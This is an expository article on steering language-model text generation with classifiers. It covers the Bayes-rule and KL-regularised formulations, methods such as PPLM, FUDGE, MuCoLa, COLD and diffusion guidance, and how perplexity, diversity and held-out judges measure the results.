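# Steering text generation with pretrained classifiers, and whether their judgements carry over to other models

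## Text classifiers, text generators and the formula that joins them

Classifier-guided text generation is a family of methods for making a language model write text with a chosen property, such as positive sentiment or freedom from insults. A second, usually much smaller model, called a classifier, recognises the property, and its score is used to steer the language model towards texts that have it. The appeal is mostly economic, because training a large language model is expensive, while training a sentiment classifier takes little more than a set of labelled reviews, and anyone can download a ready-made one. Most of the founding experiments, from 2019 onwards, used OpenAI's GPT-2 or GPT-3, which are far weaker than the company's 2026 models, but the underlying mathematics is the same for both generations.

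### Two models and Bayes' rule

A language model, here the *generator*, takes the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives a probability for the text as a whole:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

So a generator is also a probability distribution over complete texts, and the theory of steering mostly uses this description. The *base generator* is the model before any steering.

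A classifier takes a text $x$ and returns $p(a \mid x)$, the probability that the text has attribute $a$. If $a$ is positive sentiment, a classifier trained on film reviews might return 0.95 for "The soup was wonderful" and 0.05 for "The soup was awful". A classifier becomes a *steering classifier* once its score influences what a generator writes.

The goal is $p(x \mid a)$, the distribution of the generator's texts given that they are positive. Bayes' rule supplies it from the two models already at hand. The probability that a text is $x$ and is also positive factorises in two ways, as $p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$ and as $p(a)\,p(x \mid a)$. Setting them equal and dividing by $p(a)$ gives

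$$p(x \mid a) = \frac{p(x)\,p(a \mid x)}{p(a)}, \qquad p(a) = \sum_x p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$$

Since $p(a)$ is the same for every text, people usually write $p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) took this formula from image generation and used it to steer GPT-2. The generator had 345 million parameters, and the sentiment classifier had about a thousand.

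Steering by Bayes' rule is gentler than it may look. A classifier probability cannot exceed 1, so no text can become more than $1/p(a)$ times as probable as before. If half of the base generator's texts are positive, no text more than doubles. The result is the positive texts that the generator would have written anyway, with the rest thinned out. An invented generator that can finish "The soup" in only three ways shows the effect:

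| Ending | Base generator | Classifier's $p(a \mid x)$ | Steered by Bayes' rule | Steered with log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is made with leeks" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.136 |
| "tasted of soap" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| "was wonderful" | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.862 |

The probability of the complaint about soap falls almost to zero, but the neutral sentence about leeks is still the most likely. Getting warmer text than that requires abandoning Bayes' rule, or at least generalising it.

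### The general formula and its strength setting

The generalisation replaces the classifier's probability with any score $r(x)$ and adds a price for moving away from the base generator. Write $q$ for the steered generator. The task is to find the $q$ that maximises

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

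The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. A divergence of 10 nats means that texts from the steered generator are typically about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as probable under $q$ as under $p$. The divergence for a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token, so a total of 10 nats means strong steering per token in a 24-token text but weak steering per token in a thousand-token text.

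The maximisation has an exact answer, and the proof is short. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets it out line by line. First put both terms of $J$ under one sum:

$$J(q) = \beta \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{q(x)}$$

Next define a distribution $q^*$ by normalising the numerator:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Substituting $Z q^*(x)$ for the numerator gives $J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$. The first term does not depend on $q$, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when $q = q^*$, so $q^*$ is the unique optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) states that this holds when $\beta$ is positive, the score has an upper bound, and $q$ gives no probability to texts that have zero probability under the base generator $p$. Steering of this kind can therefore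 make a rare text more likely, but it cannot produce one to which $p$ gives zero probability.

A larger $\beta$ means weaker steering. When $\beta$ is very large, $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is close to 1 for every text, so the base generator is nearly unchanged. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this collapse would happen even with a flawless score. For example, a generator trained without a penalty to maximise a perfect measure of positivity would still repeat the single most positive text, so repetitive output is not in itself evidence that the classifier made a mistake.

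Bayes' rule is one case of the general formula. If $r(x) = \log p(a \mid x)$ and $\beta = 1$, then $e^{r(x)} = p(a \mid x)$, $Z = p(a)$, and $q^*$ is exactly $p(x \mid a)$. Halving $\beta$ squares the classifier's probability in the formula, which raises the probability of "was wonderful" under $q^*$ from 0.38 to about 0.55. Korbak and colleagues give the same identity but require the score to be at most zero, because $e^{r(x)}$ must be a probability.

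Log odds do not meet that condition. They are $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$ for a classifier probability $p$, and a typical two-class classifier computes them just before converting them to a probability. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used the log odds of a review classifier as the score in its "mock sentiment" experiment. Exponentiating the log odds gives the odds, which exceed 1 when $p$ exceeds one half and have no upper limit. Bayes' rule gives a text at 0.999 less than one per cent more weight than a text at 0.99, while log odds give it about ten times as much. The last column of the table shows the effect at the same $\beta = 1$. The probability of the sentence about leeks falls from 0.60 to 0.136, and the divergence from the base generator rises from 0.20 nats to 1.05.

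The problem can be partly fixed, because Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that adding a constant to every score for a given prompt leaves $q^*$ unchanged. So if the log odds have a maximum over the possible texts, subtracting it satisfies the proviso. The result is then the answer to some Bayesian question, but not to "what would this generator write, given that the text is positive?" It weights each text by how much more typical it is of positive writing than of negative writing, and so favours the texts that the classifier rates most likely to be positive. Tests with readers would be needed to show whether they also find those texts the most positive.

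### Measuring the result

A low KL divergence does not guarantee good text. The invented generator could write "is made with leeks" every time and still be only 0.51 nats from its original distribution. Researchers therefore also measure fluency and variety, and have a person or a separate model check the attribute.

Perplexity is the usual stand-in for fluency. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) gives the standard definition, which amounts to a geometric mean. If a scoring model reads a text of $N$ tokens and gives the $i$-th token probability $s_i$ in the light of those before it, then

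$$\mathrm{ppl} = \left(\frac{1}{s_1} \cdot \frac{1}{s_2} \cdots \frac{1}{s_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

A perplexity of 40 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if 40 tokens were equally likely. Lower perplexity is supposed to be better. The scoring model should be different from the one that generated the text, because steering has altered the generator's probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues, for example, scored GPT-2's output with the older GPT.

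Repetitive text can get a good perplexity score because it is easy to predict. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared perplexity with fluency marks from a large language model across 48 combinations of generator and steering method, and found a rank correlation of zero. The marks seem reliable, since they exactly matched a human rater's on 1,004 of 1,188 texts, though the raters were the researchers themselves. One steered model had repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Fine-tuned models had the opposite problem, as some of their sentences scored badly because they were inventive. A much cruder statistic, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. The carrot sentence scores 0.6 on it when it appears once and 0.3 when it appears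 twice.

Distinct n-gram scores rest on the same idea. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) introduced them in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* for chatbots that answered nearly everything with "I don't know". Distinct-1 is the number of different words, and distinct-2 the number of different two-word sequences, each divided by the total number of words generated. The score detects repetition within a single text and, if computed across the answers to many prompts, also detects a generator that gives the same answer to all of them. Scores from samples of different sizes are not comparable, because the ratio falls as the amount of text grows. Dathathri and colleagues warn that a rival system scored higher in their tests partly because they had drawn fewer samples from it.

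Recent work tends to use the two kinds of measure together. *RangeSWA* (2026) reports perplexity with word entropy and the rate of repeated four-word sequences, and says they must be read together. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines the two kinds into one number, the square of distinct-2 divided by the logarithm of perplexity.

None of these numbers measures whether the text is positive. The steering classifier's score is not a reliable measure either, because the procedure was built to raise it. The check needs a *held-out judge*, a classifier or human reader that took no part in the steering. Even held-out judges can differ widely. On unsteered GPT-2 text, Dathathri and colleagues' readers found the target sentiment in 19.3% of samples and their held-out classifier found it in 52.2%, probably because readers could answer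 "neither" while a two-way classifier has to label every sample positive or negative. A judge's result on steered text is therefore hard to interpret without the same judge's result on the base generator's text.

### Three neighbouring techniques

In much of the literature, the score $r(x)$ comes from a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices between texts instead of labels on single texts. In the common form that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the probability that a reader prefers $x_1$ to $x_2$ depends only on the difference $r(x_1) - r(x_2)$. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a single reward of 2 can't be converted to a probability the way log odds of 2 can (0.88). The sources of the training data also differ, which probably matters more. A review classifier learns what separates five-star reviews from one-star reviews. Ziegler and colleagues' reward model learned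 which continuation of a passage of fiction people found more "positive and happy". In 77% of contexts, readers preferred the output of the generator trained with that reward model to the output of the generator trained with the review classifier. The two kinds of model can overlap, though. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used a ready-made sentiment classifier instead of people to choose between texts.

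A language model trained on one class of text learns $p(x \mid a)$ directly, so it needs no separate score. CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters and more than 50 built-in control codes, works this way. Its developers had to fix the list of attributes before training, a restriction that a plug-in classifier avoids.

Activation steering adds a fixed direction to the generator's internal activations, the vectors it computes while making a prediction. The methods that Macocco and colleagues tested include one that averages the differences between activations on contrasting texts and another that takes its direction from a small classifier fitted to the activations. The second method comes close to classifier steering, but its direction stays the same whatever the generator has written so far, and it doesn't use a score for the finished text.

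### Where the score enters, and what has to carry over

The formula for $q^*$ fixes a target and leaves open how to reach it. Nobody can list every possible text, so every practical method approximates, and the score can enter at any of four places:

- The generator's hidden states, which gradients from the classifier can shift before each token.
- The token probabilities, which the score can reweight. This needs the probability that a text will *end up* positive given its opening words, and a classifier trained on complete reviews may handle "The soup was" badly.
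- The choice among finished texts, where the generator writes several and the classifier's score decides which to keep.
- Training, which changes the generator's parameters so that it approximates $q^*$ without further help.

Korbak and colleagues treat the training methods and the methods applied during generation as two ways to approximate the same target. Steered text can therefore be poor because the target was badly chosen or because a good target was poorly approximated, and these problems need different remedies.

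Transfer matters to the choice of target because the formula calls for the true relation between text and attribute, but in practice we have only a classifier fitted to particular texts. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Suppose the toxic posts on an internet forum also tend to be ungrammatical. A classifier trained on that forum may come to rely on bad grammar, and so pass toxic text from a language model that writes grammatically. This mismatch between the training text and the generated text is called distribution shift, and it means the classifier may not work on what the generator writes. Steering adds to the problem by moving the output further from the classifier's training data, which Ziegler and colleagues give as one reason for the KL penalty.

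People and other classifiers might not agree that the steered text is positive, even if the steering classifier was accurate on ordinary text. Steering pushes the generator toward text that the classifier scores highly, and some of those high scores are errors.

Because $p(x)$ and $p(a \mid x)$ are separate factors, any classifier can in principle be combined with any generator. In practice, Dathathri and colleagues' sentiment classifier took GPT-2's internal vectors as its input, so it could not simply be moved to another model. A classifier that takes plain text as input avoids this problem, but a different generator produces different text, which reintroduces distribution shift. The generator's training can also matter. Macocco and colleagues found that activation steering could push base versions of recent open models towards a chosen topic, but barely moved the instruction-tuned versions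 of the same models.

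## Steering with gradients from the classifier

Gradients from a classifier can guide changes to a generator's hidden states before it chooses the next token. For each number in those states, the gradient gives the rate at which the log-probability the classifier assigns to a desired attribute would rise if that number rose slightly. Moving all the numbers a little in the direction of the gradient makes the generator more likely to write text with that attribute. Dathathri and colleagues did this to GPT-2 without retraining it, in a method they named Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM).

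### One token of PPLM

As GPT-2 reads a text such as "The soup", every layer stores a key and a value for each token. Later predictions depend on the earlier text only through this cache, $H_t$. PPLM leaves GPT-2's parameters alone and adds a shift, $\Delta H_t$, to the cache. Each new token takes five steps:

1. GPT-2 runs forward from the current cache, and the classifier computes $\log p(a \mid x)$ from the result.
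2. A backward pass computes the gradient of that log-probability with respect to the shift, which starts at zero.
3. The shift moves one step along the gradient.
4. The first three steps repeat, for 3 to 10 rounds in all.
5. GPT-2 runs once more with the shifted cache and produces a new distribution, $\tilde{p}_{t+1}$, for the next token.

If $v$ is the gradient from step 2 and $\|v\|$ is its length, the update in step 3 is

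$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha \, \frac{v}{\|v\|^{\gamma}}$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets the steering strength, and the exponent $\gamma$ controls how much the gradient's length affects the step. At $\gamma = 1$, the setting for sentiment, every step has length $\alpha$ and the gradient determines only its direction. The shifted cache carries over to the next token, so the text moves gradually towards the attribute.

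The sentiment classifier is a single layer that takes the average of GPT-2's hidden states over the text. Dathathri and colleagues trained it on SST-5, which contains film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment. It still steered text that began with unrelated openings such as "The potato" and "The lake". When they kept the best of several samples, readers recognised the target sentiment in 73.7% of texts.

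The classifier should judge the text with its next token included, but GPT-2 has not picked that token yet, and no gradient can pass through a discrete choice between words. PPLM instead feeds GPT-2 the whole distribution as a weighted average. If "was" has probability 0.6 and "tasted" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "was" plus 0.4 times the vector for "tasted". This blend changes smoothly when the cache changes, so the gradient can pass from the classifier back to the cache. The resulting estimate covers only one token ahead, and it is biased because a network's response to a blend of two words need not equal the average of its responses to each.

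### Two safeguards for fluency

Without a restraint, these updates soon produce text that scores highly with the classifier but that GPT-2 would almost never write. One of PPLM's two defences is a penalty inside the gradient step, equal to 0.01 times the KL divergence between the shifted and the original next-token distributions. If we loosely treat 0.01 as the $\beta$ of the general formula, it would raise the classifier's probability to the hundredth power. Most of the restraint therefore probably comes from taking only a few short steps, which stop long before the optimum.

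The other defence acts after the last update. PPLM draws the token from a geometric mixture of the shifted distribution and the original one:

$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{Z}\, \tilde{p}_{t+1}^{\;g}\; p_{t+1}^{\;1-g}$$

Values of $g$ between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. Suppose steering has raised a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5 and scaled all the others down in proportion. With $g = 0.9$, the token's weight is $0.5^{0.9} \times 0.0001^{0.1}$, or about 0.21, and the other weights add up to about 0.54. Its probability in the mixture is therefore about 0.28, a little over half the steered value but still far above GPT-2's original 0.0001. If the shifted distribution had the form $p\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, the mixture would replace $\beta$ with $\beta/g$, which weakens the steering slightly.

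### The topic experiment

The best-known results for PPLM come from an experiment on topics, and they involve no trained classifier. Dathathri and colleagues wrote a list of words for each of seven topics. The science list, for example, includes "atom", "laboratory" and "research". The score was the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gave to the listed words as the next token:

$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log \sum_{i} p_{t+1}(w_i)$$

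The experiment therefore tests the gradient machinery and says little about classifiers fitted to labelled text.

Each variant produced 420 samples, three for each combination of topic and 20 neutral openings such as "The issue focused on". In variants with ranking, PPLM generated ten samples at a time, discarded the repetitive ones and kept the three with the best scores. Three annotators judged each comparison without knowing which method had produced which text.

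| Variant | On topic, by human judgement | Perplexity | Human fluency mark (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base generator | 11.1% | 39.85 | 3.60 |
| Base generator with ranking | 15.8% | 38.39 | 3.68 |
| Gradient steering | 46.9% | 43.62 | 3.39 |
| Gradient steering with ranking | 51.7% | 44.04 | 3.52 |

Gradients account for nearly all of the gain, and they make perplexity and fluency modestly worse. The small effect of ranking is partly due to the score used. With 11% of base samples on topic, keeping three out of every ten with a perfect score could have raised the share to about a third, while ranking with the word lists raised it to 15.8%.

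Steering also brought in related words that were on no list. In one science sample, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word did. Dathathri and colleagues take this as evidence that moving hidden states changes the subject of a text as well as its vocabulary. For comparison they multiplied the listed words' probabilities by eleven at every token, which put 35.7% of samples on topic against 47.8% for PPLM in the same comparison. The advantage was not uniform. On legal text the cruder method scored 63.3%, while PPLM with ranking scored 40.6% in the main experiment. Results with ranking ranged from 27.2% for military topics to 69.4% for politics. (The breakdown for gradient steering alone lists space at 4.7% and computers at 5.8%, which cannot be squared with an average of 46.9%. These are probably misprints.)

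PPLM took 270 times as long as plain GPT-2, according to figures that Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues (2024) reproduce from earlier work in *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling*. Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, applied PPLM to a chatbot and measured 148.5 seconds per token on a single consumer graphics card. To avoid this delay, they used PPLM to generate sample dialogues offline, then trained a small add-on module for each attribute on those dialogues. The modules needed 0.123 seconds per token and scored better than PPLM on both the target attribute and perplexity, though their replies were less varied.

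### Sampling the whole text at once

PPLM commits to each token before the classifier has seen how the sentence ends. Three methods from 2022 avoid this by starting with a complete draft, even a meaningless one, and revising it many times. All three define an *energy*, which is low for good texts. With a generator and one classifier it could be

$$E(x) = -\log p(x) - \lambda \log p(a \mid x)$$

Sampling texts with probability proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$ is the same as sampling from $q^*$ with the classifier's log-probability as the score and $\beta = 1/\lambda$. The methods differ in how they search for this target distribution.

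Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, ask least of the classifier, which only has to score a finished text. Their sampler masks a random token in the draft $x$. BERT, a language model that fills gaps using the words on both sides, then proposes a replacement, giving a new draft $x'$. If $b$ is BERT's probability for a token in that gap, the sampler accepts the change with probability

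$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{e^{-E(x')}\; b(x_i)}{e^{-E(x)}\; b(x'_i)}\right)$$

A change that lowers the energy is more likely to be accepted, and the $b$ terms correct for BERT's tendency to propose common words. The normalising constant $Z$, which can't be computed, cancels out of the ratio. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (2023) gives this cancellation as a primary reason for using the acceptance rule.

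The sampler needs 8 to 15 passes over the sentence, changing at most one token at a time. BERT also computes the fluency part of the energy, with each position masked in turn. A 20-token sentence therefore takes 3,200 to 6,000 evaluations of masked sentences, plus 160 to 300 calls to the classifier. BERT generates all the text, so these experiments do not show that the method can steer a left-to-right generator.

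Gradients can replace some of this trial and error. Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, represent a draft as a grid of numbers, with one logit (an unnormalised score) for every vocabulary word at every position. The grid $\tilde{y}$ is continuous, so the energy has a gradient, and the sampler can change every position at once:

$$\tilde{y} \leftarrow \tilde{y} - \eta \nabla E(\tilde{y}) + \epsilon$$

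This is Langevin dynamics. The random noise $\epsilon$ makes the samples vary; without it, the procedure would move toward a single low-energy draft. COLD typically runs 2,000 steps, reducing the noise as it goes. It then turns the grid into words by choosing, at each position, the highest-scoring word among those to which GPT-2 gives a high probability. This last step helps keep the text fluent, but the final text is no longer an exact sample from the energy.

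COLD works with any differentiable score that takes such a soft text as input. Qin and colleagues tested it with keywords, overlap with a reference text and coherence with surrounding sentences, so we can only extrapolate how well it would work with an attribute classifier. They also compared it with Mix and Match on rewriting a story's ending to fit a changed beginning. Mix and Match tended to get stuck close to the original ending, as one might expect of a sampler that changes single words.

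A grid with some 50,000 numbers per token takes a lot of memory. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, found that even their largest graphics card ran out of memory beyond 20 tokens with this representation. Their method, MuCoLa, instead adjusts the much smaller embedding vectors that the generator uses for its input tokens, which allowed up to 500 tokens. After each noisy gradient step, it replaces every vector with the nearest embedding of a real token. In early trials without this replacement, most low-energy results were garbled.

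The classifier has to use the generator's embedding table, because otherwise its gradients would refer to the wrong vectors. Kumar and colleagues therefore could not use an existing toxicity classifier. They retrained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with GPT-2's embeddings in place of its own.

MuCoLa also changes the target to ordinary samples from the generator that pass a threshold, such as a toxicity probability below 0.01, rather than texts weighted by their score. A multiplier on the classifier's term grows while a draft fails and shrinks towards zero once it passes. For the invented soup generator, a positivity threshold of 0.4 would remove the complaint about soap and leave "is made with leeks" three times as likely as "was wonderful", as in the base generator. The threshold doesn't reward text for being more positive than required, which removes one of the incentives behind over-steering.

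In a test with 10,000 harmless prompts and 25 continuations of each, plain GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of prompts. MuCoLa cut this to 8.8%, as measured by a held-out judge, while perplexity rose from 25.45 to 29.92. The best competing method, DExperts, which adjusts token probabilities with two extra language models, reached 11.8% at a perplexity of 38.20.

### Classifier guidance in text diffusion

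Diffusion models revise whole drafts by design. They learn to remove noise step by step until a clean sample remains, and developers of image generators were steering them with classifiers before the technique reached text. At noise level $t$ the model estimates $\nabla \log p_t(z)$, the direction in which a noisy vector $z$ becomes more plausible. Taking logarithms and gradients in Bayes' rule removes the constant $p(a)$ and leaves a sum:

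$$\nabla_z \log p_t(z \mid a) = \nabla_z \log p_t(z) + s\, \nabla_z \log p_t(a \mid z)$$

The guidance weight $s$ raises the classifier's probability to the power $s$. Bayes' rule gives $s = 1$, and raising $s$ has the same effect as lowering $\beta$. Later denoising steps can repair small errors that guidance introduces early on, whereas a left-to-right generator has to continue from what it has already written.

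Diffusion models for text have tended to write less fluently than left-to-right models, so Lovelace and colleagues combine the two. Their diffusion model works entirely in the vector space of Sentence-T5, an existing sentence encoder, and produces a vector of 768 numbers that represents the meaning of the next passage. A small network converts this vector into eight artificial prompt tokens, and a left-to-right model writes the passage from them.

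Steering acts on the vector of 768 numbers, where a logistic regression is enough. Adding a property means training one on the vectors of labelled sentences. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the clean vector, the classifier scores that estimate, and the gradient passes back through it, so the classifier never has to judge noisy vectors. Early estimates are poor, so the method scores 32 random variations around each and combines the results, which adds very little computation because the classifier is so small. Lovelace and colleagues report lower toxicity, lower perplexity and more variety than all their baselines, although high guidance weights reduced variety when they steered sentiment. Each new property needs only a small classifier, but the system first had to be trained on 10 million web texts.

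The reported costs and requirements of these methods differ widely:

| Method | What steering changes | What the classifier must supply | Reported running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Cached keys and values | Gradients through the generator's hidden states | 270 times GPT-2 |
| Mix and Match | One token at a time | A score for a finished text | 33.5 seconds per sample (340 million parameters) |
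| COLD | Logits for every position | Gradients through a soft text | 22.7 seconds per sample (355 million parameters) |
| MuCoLa | Input embeddings | Gradients, and the generator's embedding table | 15 to 20 times ordinary decoding |
| Diffusion Guided Language Modeling | A sentence vector | Gradients with respect to that vector | 7.4 times GPT-2 for 32 tokens, 1.7 times for 256 |

Only the times for COLD and Mix and Match come from the same machine and task. Even so, the diffusion hybrid's relative running time falls as the passage gets longer, because it computes guidance once per passage, while PPLM computes it again at every token.

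Other diffusion models work directly on tokens, typically by starting from a fully masked text and filling it in. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) gives the guided form of a step from a noisier draft $x^t$ to a cleaner one $x^s$, which in simplified notation is

$$p_\gamma(x^s \mid x^t, a) \propto p(x^s \mid x^t)\; p(a \mid x^s)^{\gamma}$$

This needs only scores from the classifier, but it needs one for every possible filling of a block. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a block of 32 tokens has $50{,}000^{32}$ fillings, which is far too many to score. The usual shortcut treats the positions as independent and multiplies one classifier factor per position, which reduces the number of scores to 1.6 million. *Exploring More to Solve More* (2026) argues that this ignores the links between tokens that meaning depends on. For instance, "not" and "bad" could each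 lower the positive score, although "not bad" is mildly approving.

One way to avoid this problem is to do without a separate classifier. In *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion*, Koulischer, Van De Velde and colleagues (2026) run a diffusion model with and without a class label and compare its predictions. By Bayes' rule, $p(a \mid x) = p(a)\,p(x \mid a)/p(x)$, so the two sets of predictions imply a class probability, which can be tracked as the model fills in the text. This probability can also be used to follow instructions such as "this class and that one" or "anything except this class". As with CTRL, though, the generator must have learned the classes during training.

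### Gradient steering on recent models

The closest recent relative of PPLM is K-Steering, from Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*. It steers instruction-tuned models of 3 to 7 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. The classifier is again small and again reads the generator's own activations, but it has two hidden layers and recognises several attributes at once, such as six conversational tones or ten debating styles. The update subtracts a multiple of a gradient from the activations at one layer:

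$$h' = h - \alpha \nabla_h \mathcal{L}(h)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls when the classifier's logits rise for wanted attributes or fall for unwanted ones. These logits have no upper limit, so the gradient does not fade as the classifier approaches certainty. The main experiments use a single step, whereas PPLM uses 3 to 10. The algorithm has neither of PPLM's fluency safeguards, so the text's coherence depends on the choice of $\alpha$. Repeated small steps improved the steering further, but repeated large steps degraded the output.

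In almost every comparison, K-Steering beat two methods that add fixed directions to the activations, and it tied in one. The scores came from a second classifier with the same design as the one used for steering. It was trained on separate data but read the same generator's final layer, so the two classifiers may make the same mistakes. Oozeer and colleagues also had a language model judge the text in the 15 cases with the largest gaps between K-Steering and one of the other methods, and its judgement matched the second classifier's in 10.

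Current models can follow instructions reliably, which GPT-2 could not, so steering methods now have to be compared with prompting. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that prompting often outperforms activation steering on AxBench, a large benchmark for steering methods. It proposes FLAS, which trains a network to move activations towards a described concept in several small steps, with no classifier at generation time. The paper reports that FLAS is the first learned method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench, using two Gemma 2 models and concepts that were not in its training data. The paths it learned were curved and differed from token to token. PPLM can also produce such paths because it recomputes the gradient at each step, but a fixed direction cannot. This suggests that recomputing the direction was worthwhile, even though PPLM did it slowly.

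## Reweighting tokens and choosing among finished texts

A classifier can also steer a generator from the outside, by raising some of its next-token probabilities and lowering others before the sampler picks a token. This requires no gradients and no access to hidden states. The rule for combining the two models is Bayes' rule again, applied to one token at a time. If $x_{<t}$ is the text so far and $x_t$ is a candidate for the next token, then

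$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; p(a \mid x_{\le t})$$

The first factor is the generator's ordinary output. The second, which accounts for nearly all the difficulty, is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, given that it starts with $x_{\le t}$.

### The expected verdict

The law of total probability splits the second factor according to how the text might end:

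$$p(a \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{x_{>t}} p(x_{>t} \mid x_{\le t})\; p(a \mid x)$$

Here $x_{>t}$ runs over every possible ending, and $x$ is the complete text. The factor is therefore the classifier's score for the complete text, averaged over the endings this particular generator would produce. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) call it the expected attribute probability in *TRACE Back from the Future*.

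Suppose only two words can follow "The soup was": "wonderful", which the classifier scores at 0.95, and "awful", which it scores at 0.05. If a generator writes "wonderful" 30% of the time, the expected score is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32. If it writes "wonderful" 90% of the time, the expected score is 0.86. The opening and the classifier are the same, so no estimate of the expected score based on the opening alone can be right for every generator.

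An ordinary classifier does not supply this number, because it learned from complete texts and its score for an opening contains no information about how the generator tends to continue. The exact sum cannot be computed either, because there are too many possible endings. *GenARM* (2024) describes the drawbacks of two shortcuts for reward models. Scoring the unfinished text with a whole-text model is inaccurate, and writing out full continuations for every token takes a lot of computation. For instance, sampling ten 20-token endings for each of 20 candidates would mean generating 4,000 tokens to choose one.

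### A classifier trained on openings

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) changes the classifier's training data instead. It includes every prefix of each labelled text and gives each prefix the label of the complete text. A prefix such as "The soup was" then appears with both labels, and the classifier's best prediction for it is the share of positive ones. That share is the expected label of the complete text, given the endings in the training data.

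At each step of generation, FUDGE takes the generator's 200 most likely tokens, appends each to the text, and runs the classifier on each result. It multiplies each token's original probability by the classifier's, rescales the products to sum to one, and samples. To limit computation, Yang and Klein used small recurrent networks as classifiers. The method needs only the generator's output probabilities, but the classifier has to split text into the same tokens as the generator.

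The classifier averages over the endings of texts like those it was trained on, so the source of those texts matters. For their experiments on poetry and topics, Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from GPT-2 Medium, the generator they were going to steer, so the endings were roughly those the generator would produce. For an experiment on formality, they used labelled English sentences from an existing dataset, so the average reflects how those sentences end.

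The poetry experiment tests planning most directly. GPT-2 was given the first line of a Shakespearean couplet and had to write a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded on 44% of 154 openings, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0% for PPLM. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time because the automatic checker used narrow rules. In one success, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear". "Clear" would have made sense as the eighth syllable, but FUDGE produced "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth.

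On the seven topics from the PPLM experiment, readers marked 74% of FUDGE's samples as on topic, compared with 45% of those from PPLM without ranking, and rated FUDGE slightly higher for fluency. FUDGE generated all 420 samples in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours. The cruder method of boosting the listed words directly often just repeated the list, and readers rated its fluency 2.50 out of 5.

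Yang and Klein did not test sentiment or toxicity. In their closest experiment, they tried to make English translations of informal Spanish more formal. The average formality score, from a classifier trained on a different subject area, rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the translations stayed about as accurate. The effect is modest, as one might expect from applying Bayes' rule without giving the classifier extra weight. Multiplying the classifier's logits by a constant would have strengthened it, but Yang and Klein chose not to, because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule.

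### Two language models in place of a classifier

FUDGE's cost grows with the number of candidates, because each one needs its own run of the classifier. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2021), in *GeDi*, obtained scores for the entire vocabulary from two runs. Their scorer is a class-conditional language model, which, like CTRL, reads a control code for "positive" or "negative" and then predicts text of that class. GeDi runs it once with each code. With equal numbers of positive and negative training texts, Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into a class probability:

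$$p(a \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{P(x_{\le t} \mid a)}{P(x_{\le t} \mid a) + P(x_{\le t} \mid \bar a)}$$

where $\bar a$ is the opposite class. A language model's probability for an opening is already a sum over all its possible endings, so this formula handles unfinished text correctly. The endings in question are again those of the training texts, such as film reviews, and may differ from those the steered generator would write.

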